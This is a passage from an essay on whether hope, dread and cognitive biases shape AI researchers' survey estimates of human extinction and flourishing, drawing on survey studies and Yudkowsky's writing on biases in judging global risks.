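Many people without any expertise in AI expect both high risks and high benefits from it. In *Whose AI?* (2022), Luye Bao and colleagues sorted respondents to a nationally representative US survey into five groups according to the risks and benefits they saw in AI. "The ambivalent" saw high risks and high benefits, "the negative" saw more risk than benefit, and "the tepid" saw slightly more benefit than risk. The other two groups saw moderate amounts of both or little of either. No group saw great benefits and hardly any risk. These groups reflect people's judgments about AI rather than their feelings.

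Positive and negative attitudes to AI may also have different sources. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) reviews research by Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway, who found that the two can coexist. Positive attitudes were associated with general trust, and negative ones with distrust of corporations. A researcher who trusts people but distrusts the companies building AI could hold both attitudes without either weakening the other.

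If hope leads researchers to give flourishing a higher probability and dread leads them to give extinction a higher one, researchers who feel both will give high estimates for both. Optimists who take extinction seriously are evidence against the idea that a single feeling determines both estimates, but they don't prove that AI researchers have set their feelings aside.

The survey of German experts can't show whether this happens, because it used a single scale from negative to positive. A new survey could measure hope and dread separately. Feelings would be a plausible influence on both estimates if, among researchers with similar beliefs about AI's power, hope predicted only higher estimates of extreme benefit and dread predicted only higher estimates of extreme harm. If neither feeling predicted either estimate, ambivalence would be a poor explanation.

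### Replies to bias explanations

Someone who suspects a bias still has to show that it affects the estimates, because it's easy to think of a bias that would explain any set of answers. If a researcher gives high probabilities to both extremes, a critic can blame field bias or hype. If the researcher gives a high probability to flourishing and a low one to extinction, the critic can blame the affect heuristic, and if both are low, a lack of imagination. Being able to name a possible bias is therefore no reason to distrust a particular answer. So far, there is little direct evidence that any of these biases affects AI researchers' estimates.

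Showing where a belief came from also doesn't show that it's false. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause extinction, wrote a 2008 chapter on how cognitive biases could distort judgments of global risks. He describes the affect heuristic and the experiments by Finucane and colleagues, but ends by warning readers not to use psychology as a substitute for argument. He advises looking for factual errors first, because if there aren't any, the psychology hardly matters.

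Seymour's essay includes the kind of argument Yudkowsky asks for. Seymour claims that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, so it can't form the further goal of eliminating people. One could reply that a system that reliably acts as if it had a goal may be just as dangerous. Neither argument depends on whether AI companies profit from talk of extinction.

This reply has a limit when the belief is a survey answer, because most people can't assess the arguments about AI themselves and so treat researchers' estimates as evidence. If researchers were repeating a number they had read somewhere, the number could still be right, but their answers would no longer be a good reason to believe it. Evidence of bias can therefore weaken the case for a 5% chance of extinction without making the true chance any lower.

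Biases can also lower estimates of harm. The affect heuristic predicts that researchers who are fond of AI will underrate its dangers. Pride in the field could lead them to exaggerate AI's power, but it could also make them less open to criticism of the field. They could also underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody has ever seen one, which makes it hard to imagine. Yudkowsky cites research showing that people who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that could happen.

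Ignorance of the arguments may have a similar effect. Field asked experts how well they knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. As with instrumental convergence, though, people who were already worried may have been more likely to look for the research.
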